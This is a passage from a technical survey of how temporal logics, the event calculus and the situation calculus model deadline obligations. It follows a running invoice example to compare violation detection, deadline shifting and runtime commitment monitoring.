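This formula is true when an invoice arrived exactly 30 days ago and the customer has not paid since. In traces B and C it is true only on day 30. A designer can add G((¬pay S[30,30] invoice) → Viol(*a*)) to make the violation constant true at that instant. A payment on day 30 counts as on time because it makes ¬pay S[30,30] invoice false.

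If the trace includes the deadline, the two encodings agree on whether a violation occurs, except when payment is made at the same instant as the invoice. In all other cases, the past formula is true at *t* + 30 exactly when an invoice arrives at time *t* and no payment comes by *t* + 30. A payment at the same instant satisfies the future formula but has no effect on the past formula, which is true 30 days later and wrongly signals a violation. Replacing "invoice" with "invoice ∧ ¬pay" removes this difference.

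Changing the interval to [30,∞) gives a formula for being overdue, which stays true until the customer pays. In trace C the three formulas have these values:

| Formula | Day 0 | Day 9 | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 35 | Day 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F[0,30] pay | false | false | true | true | true | true |
| ¬pay S[30,30] invoice | false | false | false | true | false | false |
| ¬pay S[30,∞) invoice | false | false | false | true | true | false |

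A supplier may prefer to treat the customer as in breach only after the deadline. The interval is then (30,∞), which excludes 30 itself. If time is continuous, the overdue period has no first instant, because there is always another overdue moment between day 30 and any later moment. "Violated from day 31" makes sense only in a model that counts whole days.

The exact interval [30,30] can date a single breach, but it causes a problem when a designer wants to verify a whole system. Ouaknine and Worrell explain that MTL over continuous time is undecidable, so no algorithm can always determine whether some trace satisfies a formula or whether all traces of a system do. Exact intervals cause this because a formula such as *p* ↔ F[1,1] *p* copies the value of *p* forward by exactly one time unit, and with enough of these a formula can describe the successive memory states of any computer program.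 If every interval either starts at 0 or has no upper limit, both problems become decidable in polynomial space, which is no harder than for temporal logic without times. The future encoding of the invoice norm meets that restriction, so a designer can verify the system against the future formula and use the past formula to date breaches in particular traces.

### Formulas evaluated only at recorded events

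So far each formula has had a truth value at every real time, as in the continuous semantics of MTL. In the pointwise semantics, a trace is a timed word, a sequence of timestamped events, and formulas have truth values only at those events. This suits event logs, but if no event occurs at the deadline, no formula can be evaluated then.

Bouyer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a run that is in state *a* at time 0 and enters state *c* at time 3.2. Their formula requires a later moment, at most 2 time units away, that is itself followed by *c*. It is true in the continuous semantics, because time 1 is such a moment, but false in the pointwise semantics, because the run has no recorded point between 0 and 3.2.

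Trace B, as a timed word, is a single event, the invoice at time 0. Trace C has two events, the invoice at 0 and the payment at 40. The future formula is correctly false in both. The past formula with [30,30] is never true in either. In trace C the only point after the deadline is day 40, when the invoice is 40 days old, not 30. The [30,∞) version fails too, because the event on day 40 is the payment itself and ¬pay is false there. A version of "since" that ignores the present moment would be true on day 40 and detect the late payment, but trace B still has no point at which it could be true.

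The future formula has a different problem when the record is still growing. *Revisiting the expressiveness of Metric Temporal Logic* (Foughali, 2026) defines the duration of a finite timed word as the timestamp of its last event. Trace B therefore has the same timed word on day 5 as on day 35. Any program that uses only this word must give the same verdict on both days, so it either reports a violation too early or never reports one. If it evaluates F[0,30] pay on the record so far, it reports a violation on day 0.

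The usual remedy is to add clock ticks, which are events that only mark the passage of time. With a tick every day, day 30 is a recorded point and the past formula is true there. The formula also has the correct truth value on every earlier day, since it doesn't depend on later events.

D'Souza and Prabhakar (2005), in *On the expressiveness of MTL in the pointwise and continuous semantics*, proved that the pointwise semantics is strictly less expressive than the continuous semantics for finite traces. Foughali, in a preprint, points out that their proof assumes that no two events have the same timestamp. Without this assumption, each semantics can express something the other cannot. For example, the pointwise semantics can distinguish "*b*, then *a*, both at time 1" from "*a*, then *b*, both at time 1", but the continuous semantics cannot, because it records only that both happened at time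 1.

Ties like this are common in accounts that store dates without times. Suppose a supplier charges for a reminder only if it is sent before the customer pays, and the log has a reminder and a payment both stamped day 30. The pointwise semantics can use their order in the log to determine whether the charge applies, but the continuous semantics discards that order. Foughali proposes a mixed semantics that keeps both the order of simultaneous events and the moments between events.

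### Why time has to keep advancing

A deadline makes an achievement obligation behave like a safety property only if time keeps advancing, as Henzinger (1992) argues in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*.

Suppose an infinite trace starts with an invoice on day 0 and continues with events on day 15, day 22.5, day 26.25 and so on, each halving the time left until day 30. None of these events is a payment, so F[0,30] pay is false on day 0. But after any finite number of them there is still time to pay. No finite part of the trace shows a violation, so by the usual definition the norm is not a safety property.

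Logicians call such traces Zeno traces. Henzinger handles them by defining safety relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. If the model admits only infinite traces whose timestamps eventually exceed every bound, each trace without a timely payment reaches a point after day 30, and the part of the trace up to that point proves the breach. MTL semantics usually include this requirement, called time divergence or non-Zenoness. Without it, a customer could avoid breach by performing infinitely many actions before the deadline.

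A trace that advances by a whole day at each step cannot be Zeno. Zeno traces are possible in dense time, where there is always another moment between any two. Dense time also affects how a logic can describe actions. Dignum and Kuiper found obligations and actions fairly easy to combine in discrete time, but not in dense time. One likely reason is that dense time has no next moment, so a logic cannot define "pay immediately" as "pay in the next state" or treat an action as taking one step, as a discrete logic can. Dignum and Kuiper replaced the discrete framework with a branching one over dense time, in which they could define all the types of deadline from their earlier logic.

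### Labelling a timed trace with obligations

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk use real-valued times but keep the trace as a sequence of separate states. Each norm (*c*, φ, *ttf*) combines a trigger, a content and a time limit. They see a close match between these norms and MTL formulas of the form G(*c* → F[0,*ttf*] φ), but leave a detailed comparison to later work. Their semantics represents the obligation and its violation explicitly, as labels on the states of a trace.

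Each trace is a timed state sequence, an infinite sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … with times *t*₀, *t*₁, *t*₂, … At each step, either the state may change while the time stays the same, or the time advances while the state stays the same, so actions take no time. The times must eventually exceed every bound, which excludes Zeno traces. Trace B has states after day 30 even though nothing happens, because the sequence must include steps in which only time passes.

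Every state *i* has two sets of labels, O(*i*) for obligations in force and V(*i*) for violations. Each label is a pair (*n*, *d*) of a norm and a deadline. If *n* is the invoice norm, (*n*, 30) in O(*i*) means that the customer is still obliged to pay by day 30, and (*n*, 30) in V(*i*) means that the customer missed that deadline. Unlike Viol(*a*), the pair identifies what the customer failed to do. A teacher who deducts marks for each day an assignment is late can use the deadline in the label to calculate the deduction.

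Hindriks and van Riemsdijk start with every possible labelling, including absurd ones, and add constraints that eliminate the unsuitable ones:

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Detachment | If *c* is true and φ is false in state *i*, and no norm blocks or cancels *n* there, then (*n*, *t*ᵢ + *ttf*) is in O(*i*). |
| Fulfilment | If φ is true in a state, that state has no obligation to achieve φ. |
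| Deadline termination | For norms that the modeller has listed as ending at the deadline, the obligation is absent once the deadline has passed. |
| Persistence | Where the other constraints do not settle whether an obligation is in force, it has the same status as in the last state where they do. |
| Initial state | No obligation is in force at the start unless another constraint requires it. |
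| Violation | If (*n*, *d*) is in O(*i*) and *t*ᵢ₊₁ is later than *d*, then (*n*, *d*) is in V(*i*+1) and in V of every later state. |

Deadline termination is optional because only some obligations end at their deadlines. A customer who misses a 30-day deadline to pay an invoice still owes the money on day 31, but a baker has no reason to deliver a wedding cake after the wedding.

The main theorem is that several combinations of these constraints determine a unique obligation labelling for a trace. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk only outline the proof, but the idea is simple. The detachment and initial-state constraints settle the first state. In each later state, either a constraint settles whether an obligation is in force or persistence carries over its status from the previous state. Without persistence, an obligation could disappear between states for no reason. The initial-state constraint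 prevents a trace from beginning with obligations that no norm created. Their persistence constraint mentions only the content φ, but it must also preserve the deadline, since otherwise a labelling could change day 30 to day 50 from one state to the next.

The theorem covers obligations but does not cover violations. The violation constraint specifies when a violation must appear but not when it must be absent, so a labelling that wrongly marks the customer in trace A as missing a deadline on day 3 still satisfies it. Taking the smallest violation labelling that meets the constraint removes these false violations, which is presumably the intention.

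The content φ also has to identify the particular invoice or fine. If φ is only "the customer has paid", it stays true after the first payment, and a second invoice creates no obligation because detachment requires φ to be false. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk give the example of someone who receives two 50-euro fines within two weeks, and distinguish the two obligations by their deadlines. But the fulfilment constraint removes every obligation with the same content, whatever its deadline, so one payment of 50 euros would settle both fines.

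### Ringing alarms and repeated announcements

A norm with a relative deadline can apply again before the first deadline has passed. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk call the resulting problem deadline shifting and illustrate it with two ways of emptying a building.

When an alarm rings, people must leave within 10 minutes. If the alarm keeps ringing, the trigger "the alarm is ringing" is true at minutes 0, 2 and 4, so the norm would create obligations with deadlines at minutes 10, 12 and 14, but only the deadline at minute 10 should count. In a second example, someone announces over a loudspeaker that everyone must leave within 10 minutes, then repeats the announcement 2 minutes later. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk argue that this moves the deadline to minute 12. A person who leaves at minute 11 is therefore late in the alarm case but on time in the announcement case.

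The alarm norm and the announcement norm have the same triggers and time limits, so the modeller has to specify how they differ, using two relations between norms. If norm *n* blocks norm *n*′, then *n*′ cannot create an obligation while an obligation from *n* is in force. If *n* cancels *n*′, then applying *n* removes obligations that *n*′ created earlier. The alarm norm blocks itself, so (*n*, 10) is the only label at minute 2. The announcement norm cancels its own earlier applications, so (*n*, 12) replaces (*n*, 10).

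A norm that blocks itself can still apply. If a labelling omitted the obligation when the alarm first rang, nothing would be in force to block the norm, so the detachment constraint would require the obligation. Only labellings that include the obligation satisfy the constraint.

Blocking can give an unwanted result when obligations end at their deadlines. Suppose the modeller lists the alarm norm among those whose obligations end this way, and someone is still inside at minute 11 with the alarm ringing. The old obligation has ended, so it no longer blocks a new one, and the norm creates an obligation with a deadline at minute 21. The person has violated the first obligation but has ten more minutes before the next violation. A modeller who wants the original duty to continue must leave the norm off that list.

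The invoice norm also needs blocking if its trigger is "the customer has received the invoice", because this stays true after day 0. Without blocking, a state on day 10 would create an obligation due by day 40, and each later state would add another. The problem does not arise if the trigger is the arrival of the invoice, which is true only when it happens. A supplier who sends the same invoice twice still has to decide whether the second copy restarts the 30 days.

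Hindriks and van Riemsdijk note that Dignum and Kuiper had already written a formula in which the deadline runs only from the first time the trigger becomes true. This handles the alarm but not the announcement. MTL can express both. The formula G(alarm → F[0,10] out) already gives the alarm reading, because the first ring imposes the earliest deadline and later rings cannot relax it. For the announcement, the formula has to let a new announcement replace the old deadline:

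G(announcement → F(0,10] (out ∨ announcement))

The interval excludes 0 so that an announcement cannot satisfy its own requirement. The formula's weakness is that it is true of a trace in which someone repeats the announcement every two minutes forever and nobody ever leaves.

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk exclude such cases by also requiring every chain of shifted deadlines to be finite. A trace with endless announcements and nobody leaving then has no acceptable labelling. This keeps the theory consistent with the idea that a deadline must eventually arrive, but it doesn't help someone observing the building, because any finite number of extensions is allowed and so no finite record can show that there have been too many. A limit on the number of extensions, or on their total length, would restore a deadline that an observer can check.

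They prove that, under the finite-chain constraint, an obligation that is never fulfilled eventually leads to a violation, provided norms cancel only themselves. If one norm can cancel another, an obligation may end without being fulfilled or violated. In their example, a duty to prepare a lecture in time cancels a duty to finish a paper.

### Why the violation may appear late

The violation constraint places the label in the first state of the sequence whose time is later than the deadline. Nothing requires that state to come soon after it. Suppose trace C has only three states, and the invoice norm blocks itself:

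| State | Time | Situation | Obligations | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ | day 0 | invoice received, not paid | (*n*, 30) | none |
| *s*₁ | day 40 | invoice received, not paid | (*n*, 30) | (*n*, 30) |
| *s*₂ | day 40 | invoice received, paid | none | (*n*, 30) |

The remaining states, in which only time passes, keep the labels of *s*₂. The violation appears on day 40, ten days after the deadline and before the payment. Time and the state cannot change in the same step, so the sequence must reach day 40 with the invoice still unpaid before the customer can pay. In the pointwise semantics of MTL, the customer has paid at every point of the corresponding trace that falls after the deadline.

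If the sequence also had a state at exactly day 30, the violation would not appear there, because the constraint requires a later time. With one time step per day, it appears on day 31, and with one per hour, an hour after the deadline. No step size gives the first moment after the deadline, because dense time has no such moment. The label still contains the correct deadline, so a supplier who finds the violation on day 40 can work out that the payment is ten days late.

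Hindriks and van Riemsdijk suggest limiting the gap between successive times to match how often the organisation checks for violations. This is reasonable for a model of enforcement, where a breach has no effect until someone discovers it. It is less suitable if the law attaches consequences to the breach itself, such as interest from day 31. The modeller then has to compute these from the deadline in the label, not from the time of the first state where the label appears.

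### Social expectations and timed automata

*A rule language for modelling and monitoring social expectations in multi-agent systems* (Cranefield, 2005) presents a language for agents that check each other's behaviour while the system runs. The language combines branching time with intervals like those of MTL, and has operators for past and future. Its intervals may use relative times, such as "within one week", or calendar dates. An additional operator stores the current time, rounded down to the start of a unit such as the week or month. A rule can therefore require rent to be paid by the end of the calendar month, a deadline that cannot be expressed as a fixed number of days after a trigger.

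In Cranefield's example, an agent sells market reports. A customer has one week to accept the price and pay. After payment, the seller must send a report in each of the next 52 weeks, unless the customer cancels. The rule sets a separate deadline for each week, so if the seller has not yet sent that week's report, it must do so before the week ends.

When the left-hand side of a rule matches the history so far, a monitoring program adds the right-hand side, with its details filled in, to a list of current expectations. At every new state, the program rewrites each expectation until that expectation becomes true or false. Agents create a new state only when they act or observe an event they consider significant, so the program may detect a missed report late, as in the three-state version of trace C. Cranefield also assumes that agents date actions by when messages were sent. This works if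 deadlines are much longer than clock errors and delivery delays, as a 30-day deadline is.

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk object that this language does not separate norms from the obligations they create and does not address deadline shifting. The list of current expectations keeps individual obligations apart at run time, but rules cannot refer to them. *Modelling and Monitoring Interdependent Expectations* (Cranefield, Winikoff and Vasconcelos, 2011) uses a later logic with operators for the existence, fulfilment and violation of an expectation. One rule can then apply because someone has violated another rule, but the logic's operators have no time intervals.

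Timed automata represent deadlines with clocks. A timed automaton, as Bouyer and colleagues define it, is a finite-state machine with a finite set of clocks that advance together. A transition may require a clock's value to be in a given interval, and may reset clocks to zero. For the invoice norm, the arrival of an invoice resets a clock *x* and moves the automaton from "idle" to "pending", and a payment while *x* ≤ 30 moves it to "met". The customer is in breach whenever the automaton is in "pending" with *x* > 30. In trace B, the automaton reaches this condition without any event, because *x* keeps increasing while it is in "pending". A designer can use standard algorithms to check whether a system can reach the breach condition.

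Aştefănoaei, de Boer and Dastani proposed a semantics for timed normative multi-agent systems on this basis in 2010. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk criticise it for representing norms only as clocks and conditions on clocks, without explicitly distinguishing a norm from the obligations it creates. The clocks also limit how many obligations the automaton can track. One clock, for the oldest unpaid invoice, is enough if any payment settles every open invoice. But if each invoice needs its own payment, each open invoice also needs its own clock, so the designer has to decide in advance how many invoices can be open at once.

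## Deadlines in the event calculus

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the event calculus in 1986 as a way to reason about events in logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules that a computer can execute. In the event calculus, properties of the world change only when an event happens. This suits contracts, because a log of invoices, deliveries and payments is already a list of events. But it makes a missed deadline hard to derive, because the event calculus has no equivalent of a timed automaton's clock, which keeps running while nobody acts.

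### Events and fluents

A fluent is a property that events switch on and off, such as "the customer owes the money". The modeller lists which events happen and when, using Happens(*e*, *t*), and describes their effects with Initiates(*e*, *f*, *t*) and Terminates(*e*, *f*, *t*), meaning that event *e* switches fluent *f* on or off at time *t*. From these, the axioms work out HoldsAt(*f*, *t*), which means that *f* is true at *t*. There are many versions of the axioms. The one in Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, comes down to two rules:

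HoldsAt(*f*, *t*) ← Happens(*e*, *s*) ∧ Initiates(*e*, *f*, *s*) ∧ *s* < *t* ∧ ¬Clipped(*s*, *f*, *t*)

Clipped(*s*, *f*, *t*) ← Happens(*e*, *r*) ∧ Terminates(*e*, *f*, *r*) ∧ *s* < *r* < *t*

In words, a fluent is true at *t* if an earlier event switched it on and no event in between switched it off. A fluent therefore persists by default, so the modeller needs no rule to carry it from one day to the next. The sign ¬ stands for negation as failure, which means the program treats a statement as false if it cannot derive it. This is safe only if the record of events is complete.

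Because the inequalities are strict, a fluent is not yet true at the moment of the event that starts it, and is still true at the moment of the event that ends it.

Two rules represent the obligation to pay invoice *i*:

Initiates(invoice(*i*), owes(*i*), *t*)

Terminates(pay(*i*), owes(*i*), *t*)

In trace A, owes(*i*) is true from day 1 to day 20, and in trace C from day 1 to day 40. In trace B it is true from day 1 onwards, which is correct, but nothing distinguishes day 31 from day 29. A fluent for the violation would need an event to make it true, and trace B has no event after day 0.

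### Adding a deadline event

One remedy is to let the invoice itself produce a second event 30 days later:

Happens(deadline(*i*), *t* + 30) ← Happens(invoice(*i*), *t*)

Initiates(deadline(*i*), viol(*i*), *t*) ← HoldsAt(owes(*i*), *t*) ∧ ¬Happens(pay(*i*), *t*)

The program derives the deadline event from the invoice. No agent performs the event, and it does not appear in the log. If the customer still owes the money when the event happens, the event initiates viol(*i*).

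| Trace | Events, including the derived one | owes(*i*) is true | viol(*i*) is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | invoice day 0, payment day 20, deadline day 30 | days 1 to 20 | never |
| B | invoice day 0, deadline day 30 | from day 1 | from day 31 |
| C | invoice day 0, deadline day 30, payment day 40 | days 1 to 40 | from day 31 |

Without the condition ¬Happens(pay(*i*), *t*), a payment on day 30 would count as late, because owes(*i*) is still true on that day. In trace C, viol(*i*) stays true after day 40 because no rule makes it false.

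These axioms can derive a violation before the deadline has passed. On day 5, when the log contains only the invoice, the program can already derive the deadline event on day 30 and viol(*i*) on day 31. This correctly predicts what will happen if nobody acts, and the program withdraws the conclusion once someone adds the day 20 payment to the log. However, it would be wrong to report on day 5 that the customer has violated the obligation. A program that monitors a running contract must therefore query only days that have already passed, and it needs today's date from outside the axioms to do so.

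In InstAL, an institutional action language developed by Owen Cliffe, Marina De Vos and Julian Padget, an obligation is a fluent obl(*a*, *d*, *v*) that names an act, a deadline event and a violation event. It stays true until *a* or *d* occurs, and if *d* occurs first, the model generates *v*. The invoice obligation becomes obl(pay, deadline, latePayment), and other rules can attach consequences to latePayment as they would to any event. The deadline can also be an event such as "the buyer leaves the store". But InstAL derives no violation from trace B until someone adds the deadline event to the trace.

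### Clock ticks and stored due dates

A second remedy is to supply the date through clock ticks. *Monitoring Time-Aware Social Commitments with Reactive Event Calculus*, by Chesani, Mello and colleagues, takes this approach because its monitor updates fluents only when an event arrives and cannot otherwise register that time has passed. Each "tick" event gives the monitor the current time. The same ticks serve every open obligation, whereas deadline events require a separate timer for each, but the monitor may detect a breach late, by up to the interval between two ticks.

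It is also possible to derive a breach without any event, by storing the due date in the fluent and comparing it with the time of the query:

Initiates(invoice(*i*), owes(*i*, *t* + 30), *t*)

Overdue(*i*, *t*) ← HoldsAt(owes(*i*, *d*), *t*) ∧ *t* > *d*

Here a payment ends owes(*i*, *d*) whatever the value of *d*. Overdue is not a fluent, so no event has to make it true. It is true from day 31 in trace B, from day 31 to day 40 in trace C, and never in trace A. A payment on day 30 needs no special condition, because owes(*i*, 30) is already false on day 31. However, Overdue is false again on day 41 of trace C, so a supplier looking for a past breach has to check whether it was ever true. A timer or a user also has to prompt the program to evaluate the rule on day 31.

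Giannikis and Daskalopulu (2006), in *e-Contract Representation for Defeasible Temporal Reasoning and Conflict Management*, store the due date in this way. In their example, a retailer must pay a wholesaler within 21 days of delivery. If an obligation is still in force at its due date and the debtor has not performed, a general axiom ends it and creates a repair obligation with a new deadline, without needing a deadline event. A retailer who misses the due date must then pay a higher price within the next 5 days.

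Their rules also show how easily a stored due date can cause an error. The rule that starts the retailer's obligation sets the due date at the delivery time plus 21, but the printed rule that ends it uses the payment time plus 21. If delivery is on day 0 and payment on day 10, the payment ends a nonexistent obligation due on day 31 and leaves the one due on day 21 in force. Leaving the due date open in the terminating rule corrects this.

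Giannikis and Daskalopulu add the condition that an action changes the state of the contract only if the agent has both the practical ability and the legal power to perform it. If someone with no authority to pay for the retailer made a transfer, it would appear in the payment log but would not end the obligation. They also use separate repair rules for debtors who could have performed and debtors who lacked the ability or the power.

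The choice between these devices depends mostly on what has to happen when the deadline passes. A stored due date is enough for auditing a finished contract. If the breach must trigger something on day 31, such as a reminder or a penalty, the system needs an event on that day, from a timer or a tick.

### Commitments and their life cycle

A social commitment is an obligation that one agent, the debtor, has towards another, the creditor. Chesani and colleagues monitor such commitments with the reactive event calculus, an implementation that updates its conclusions as each event arrives. In their notation, the obligation from the invoice of day 0 is

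C(customer, supplier, property(e(1, 30), paid))

The letter *e* (existential) marks an achievement obligation, here with an interval from day 1 to day 30. The letter *u* (universal) marks a maintenance obligation. The monitor calculates the interval when the triggering event arrives, so a single rule covers every invoice.

Treating times as numbers also lets a constraint solver detect some impossible deadlines before anyone relies on them. *Social Commitments in Time*, by Torroni, Chesani and colleagues, gives the example of a hotel coupon that expires today but is valid only during a future spring break. These two periods do not overlap, so the guest can never use the coupon.

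Chesani and colleagues represent the status of a commitment as a fluent. A commitment becomes active when an event creates it, and can then become satisfied, violated or cancelled. They distinguish cancellation, which requires the agent to act, from violation, which follows from a failure to act. The creditor can also release the debtor, or an event can replace the commitment with one that has a different debtor, creditor or interval. A conditional commitment is active until its condition comes true, which creates an ordinary commitment. If the condition has a deadline that passes first, the conditional commitment expires without being violated.

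For example, a car owner who receives a fine on day 31 has from day 32 to day 61 to pay it. Contesting the fine on day 40 cancels the commitment to pay and creates a new commitment to provide evidence between day 41 and day 45. Contesting the fine on day 62 would not cancel the commitment to pay, because the axioms allow cancellation only up to the deadline.

An existential commitment becomes violated if it is still active when any event happens after the end of its interval. The event need not be related to the commitment, so another customer's order on day 33 would be enough to trigger the violation if this customer has not paid. But if trace B is the complete record, the commitment stays active forever. In trace C, the late payment on day 40 itself triggers the violation.

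Chesani and colleagues are aware of this and suggest setting an alarm event for the instant after the deadline. With an alarm on day 31, traces B and C both contain a violation that starts on that day. The alarm cannot go off on day 30 because the axioms require a time strictly later than the deadline. An earlier version of the axioms allowed a violation at the deadline as well as after it. That version also accepted payment up to and including the deadline, so a payment on day 30 would have made the commitment both satisfied and violated.

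Their car-rental example shows why late detection matters. A car breaks down on day 13, and the agency has until day 15 to replace it but does so only on day 18. The contract grants the customer $20 for each day of delay, and Chesani and colleagues report that the agency becomes committed to paying $60. However, the payment rule applies only if the replacement commitment is already violated when the new car arrives, and the trace they list has no event between day 14 and day 18. Under the printed axioms, the new car's arrival itself causes the violation, and a fluent becomes true only after the event that starts it, so the rule does not apply. An alarm on day 16 would solve the problem. The same problem arises in trace C for a supplier who charges interest when a late payment arrives.

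A universal condition does not depend on the deadline in this way, but its violation also appears only when an event occurs. For example, the agency guarantees that the car will work for the whole rental period. "The car works" is still true when the breakdown is reported on day 13, so the violation appears at the next event, a payment on day 14.

In this model the violated state is final, so traces B and C end in the same state even though only one supplier has the money. Torroni and colleagues propose a separate state for partial violation, which would apply to a debtor who misses the deadline but performs afterwards.

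### Running the monitor

Chesani and colleagues tested their monitor on the car-rental contract with 200 customers and 6,000 events. The monitor processed the events in 277 seconds on a laptop, and the slowest event took 294 milliseconds. Multiplying the number of contract clauses by up to 50 made no significant difference. Increasing the agency's fleet from 200 cars to 20,000 raised the longest processing time for an event to about 2.5 seconds.

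The monitor keeps every event, so each new one takes longer to process than the last. This affects how often the clock should tick. One tick a day adds 3,650 events in ten years, which is fewer than the test contained, but one tick a second adds 86,400 events a day. Timers that go off only at deadlines avoid this slowdown. Another option, which the team left to future work, is to discard events once they are too old to matter.

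A monitor must also not retract what it has reported, since people may already have acted on it. Chesani and colleagues call this property irrevocability. In their example of a violation, a husband promises to have food ready, without specifying what kind, then buys pizza at time 20 and chicken at time 30. The monitor first reports that he kept his promise with pizza, and later adds a second answer in which he kept it with chicken. The second answer arises because the kind of food is a variable with no fixed value. For an invoice, fixing the invoice number and the amount when the commitment begins guards against the same problem.

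Earlier programs also used the event calculus to track contracts. One, written in Java by Farrell and colleagues, follows a contract's normative state, meaning which obligations and permissions are in force, as events arrive. Chesani and colleagues object that such purpose-built programs have no direct link to a logical definition of the calculus, which makes it hard to prove that their answers are correct or irrevocable. Their own monitor runs the axioms directly, so its answers are guaranteed to follow from them. The axioms can still put a violation at the wrong time, as the car-rental example shows.

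### Obligations that start at once or after a delay

In *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus* (2014), Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn argued that the standard calculus does not fit legal norms well, mainly because Initiates makes a fluent true from the next instant. Some obligations, such as the duty to remove one's shoes on entering a mosque, apply at the instant they are triggered, while others begin only after a delay.

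They also point out that Initiates does not guarantee that an event has started anything. If one event initiates a fluent at time 10 and another initiates the same fluent at time 20, the fluent is true from time 11 and the later event has no effect. This is harmless for a light switch, but if two invoices both initiate a single fluent "the customer owes money", the second debt is not recorded separately.

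The extension adds a predicate DHoldsAt, meaning that an obligation is in force at a given time. The event trigger(*O*, *N*) brings obligation *O* into force *N* time units later, where *N* may be zero. Each obligation includes its type and start time, so invoices from day 0 and day 10 create different obligations. A predicate DTerminates ends an obligation, and a deadline event marks the time by which the debtor must perform.

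The standard calculus can express the delay without new predicates. A rule can derive a later event from the trigger, as the invoice produced the deadline event above, and that later event can start the obligation. An obligation that begins at the instant of its trigger requires a change, because under the standard definition of HoldsAt, a fluent holds only after the event that initiates it.

Hashmi and colleagues then write axioms for each type of obligation in their classification:

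| Type | When it is in force | When it is violated |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | for one instant, because the trigger both starts and ends it | the content is missing at that instant |
| Achievement | from its start until fulfilment or the deadline event | the deadline event occurs while it is in force and the content is missing |
| Preemptive achievement | as above, but it ends one instant after its start if the content was achieved earlier | as above |
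| Maintenance | throughout its interval | the content is missing at any instant in the interval |

The content of an obligation may be an event, such as a payment, or a fluent, such as a positive balance. It counts as missing at an instant if it neither happens as an event nor holds as a fluent at that instant. A violation is itself an event, so other rules can react to it. One group of axioms specifies when performing a further obligation compensates for a violation.

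Under an Australian consumer code, for example, a telephone company has a punctual obligation to acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by phone. If a customer complains by phone at time *t* and the company does not acknowledge the complaint at *t*, the axioms imply a violation at *t* without requiring a later event.

The invoice creates an achievement obligation. In trace A, it is in force from day 0 to day 20, when the payment ends it. In traces B and C, the obligation is still in force when the deadline event occurs on day 30, and no payment happens that day, so a violation event also occurs on day 30. The deadline event ends the obligation, so the payment in trace C cannot fulfil it. The axioms do not generate the deadline event, so the modeller has to add a rule for it or include it in the trace.

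Some of the axioms are less general than the classification. The violation axiom for achievement obligations applies only to those that end on fulfilment. Without this restriction, an obligation that stayed in force after a payment on day 20 would wrongly be treated as unfulfilled on day 30. But the restriction also means that no axiom derives a violation for an achievement obligation that persists after fulfilment.

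Preemptive payment brings back the original difficulty. Suppose a customer pays before the invoice arrives on day 0. The obligation should then end on day 1, but the axiom for this requires an event of any kind to happen on that day. If the log for day 1 is empty, the obligation remains in force until day 30. No payment happens then, so the axioms imply that the customer has breached an obligation already fulfilled. Treating the content of the obligation as a lasting fluent, "the invoice is paid", avoids the error because that fluent is still true at the deadline.

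Hashmi and colleagues sketch a correctness proof for punctual obligations only. It shows that, under the axioms, such an obligation is in force at exactly one instant, and that a violation event implies the obligation's content did not hold at that instant. They describe the proofs for the other types as essentially similar, but given the preemptive axiom, those types seem to need separate checking.

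### The same classification in the situation calculus

*Specifying an Obligation Taxonomy in the Non-Markovian Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2025) translates this classification into the situation calculus, an older logic of action in which a situation is a history of actions. The initial situation is *S*₀, and do(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from performing action *a* in *s*. In the non-Markovian version, the effects of an action may depend on earlier situations as well as the current one.

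Kalala and colleagues use the situation calculus and represent an obligation as Oblg(φ, *s*) instead of as a fluent. This formula means that φ is true in every situation that is an ideal alternative to *s*, which is how standard deontic logic interprets "it ought to be that φ". In their running example, unlocking a door creates an obligation to lock it again. They see GOLOG, a programming language based on the situation calculus, as the main advantage over the event calculus, and they plan to use it for smart contracts.

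An achievement obligation between situations *s*₁ and *s*₂ requires Oblg(φ, *s*) to hold at every situation from *s*₁ to *s*₂. The definitions of the preemptive and non-preemptive variants also require φ to be true at some point by *s*₂, so an obligation exists only if it is fulfilled. Under the non-preemptive definition, the customer in trace B never had an obligation to pay within 30 days, because the customer did not pay. The definition of maintenance obligations has the same flaw. Moving the fulfilment clause into a separate definition of compliance would correct all three definitions.

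The violation conditions for the two variants also appear to contain a slip. As printed, the non-preemptive condition requires every situation to lie between *s*₁ and *s*₂ and to make φ false, which is impossible if any situation lies outside the interval. Replacing "and" with "implies" gives the sensible reading that φ is false throughout the interval.

Kalala and colleagues prove four lemmas, two about punctual obligations and two about perdurant obligations (those that remain in force after a violation). None covers ordinary achievement obligations. The lemma about when a punctual obligation is in force is sound. The lemma about its violation states that the obligation was in force and its content was false, but the definition of violation requires only that the content be false. By that definition, a customer who has never received an invoice violates an obligation to pay by not having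 paid. One lemma about perdurant obligations states that the obligation is in force from *s*₁ to *s*₂, but the definition and the proof cover only the part of that interval from the deadline onwards.

The perdurant type is the closest match for an unpaid invoice, since the debt normally remains after the due date. Its violation condition requires φ to be false in every situation from the start up to the deadline. This gives the right result for traces B and C if there is a situation at the deadline, but trace B has none, because a new situation arises only when an action occurs and the last action is the invoice on day 0. The paper treats compensation like one of Raymond Reiter's "natural actions", which must occur as soon as their preconditions are true. A natural action on day 30 would give trace B the missing situation and serve the same purpose as the deadline event in the event calculus.

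## What happens to the obligation after the deadline

The formula O(ρ ≤ δ) represents an obligation to achieve ρ before δ. It marks a violation at the deadline if an agent has not paid an invoice or delivered a wedding cake, but it does not specify whether the obligation continues afterwards. The agent must still pay a late invoice but no longer has to deliver the cake. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk represent this difference by listing the norms whose obligations end at the deadline. Governatori and colleagues, in their 2007 paper on deadlines, use separate rules for starting, ending, violating and sanctioning an obligation, which a modeller can combine differently for an invoice and a cake.

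### Defeasible rules and defeaters

Legal rules have exceptions. Suppose a supplier's terms require payment within 30 days, and a later clause exempts customers who dispute the invoice. In classical logic, the two clauses contradict each other when a customer disputes an invoice. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, supports its conclusion only if no applicable rule defeats it. If the modeller ranks the exemption above the payment rule, a customer who disputes the invoice has no obligation to pay. Governatori and colleagues chose a defeasible logic because it can distinguish such an exception from a violation, even though the customer has not paid in either case.

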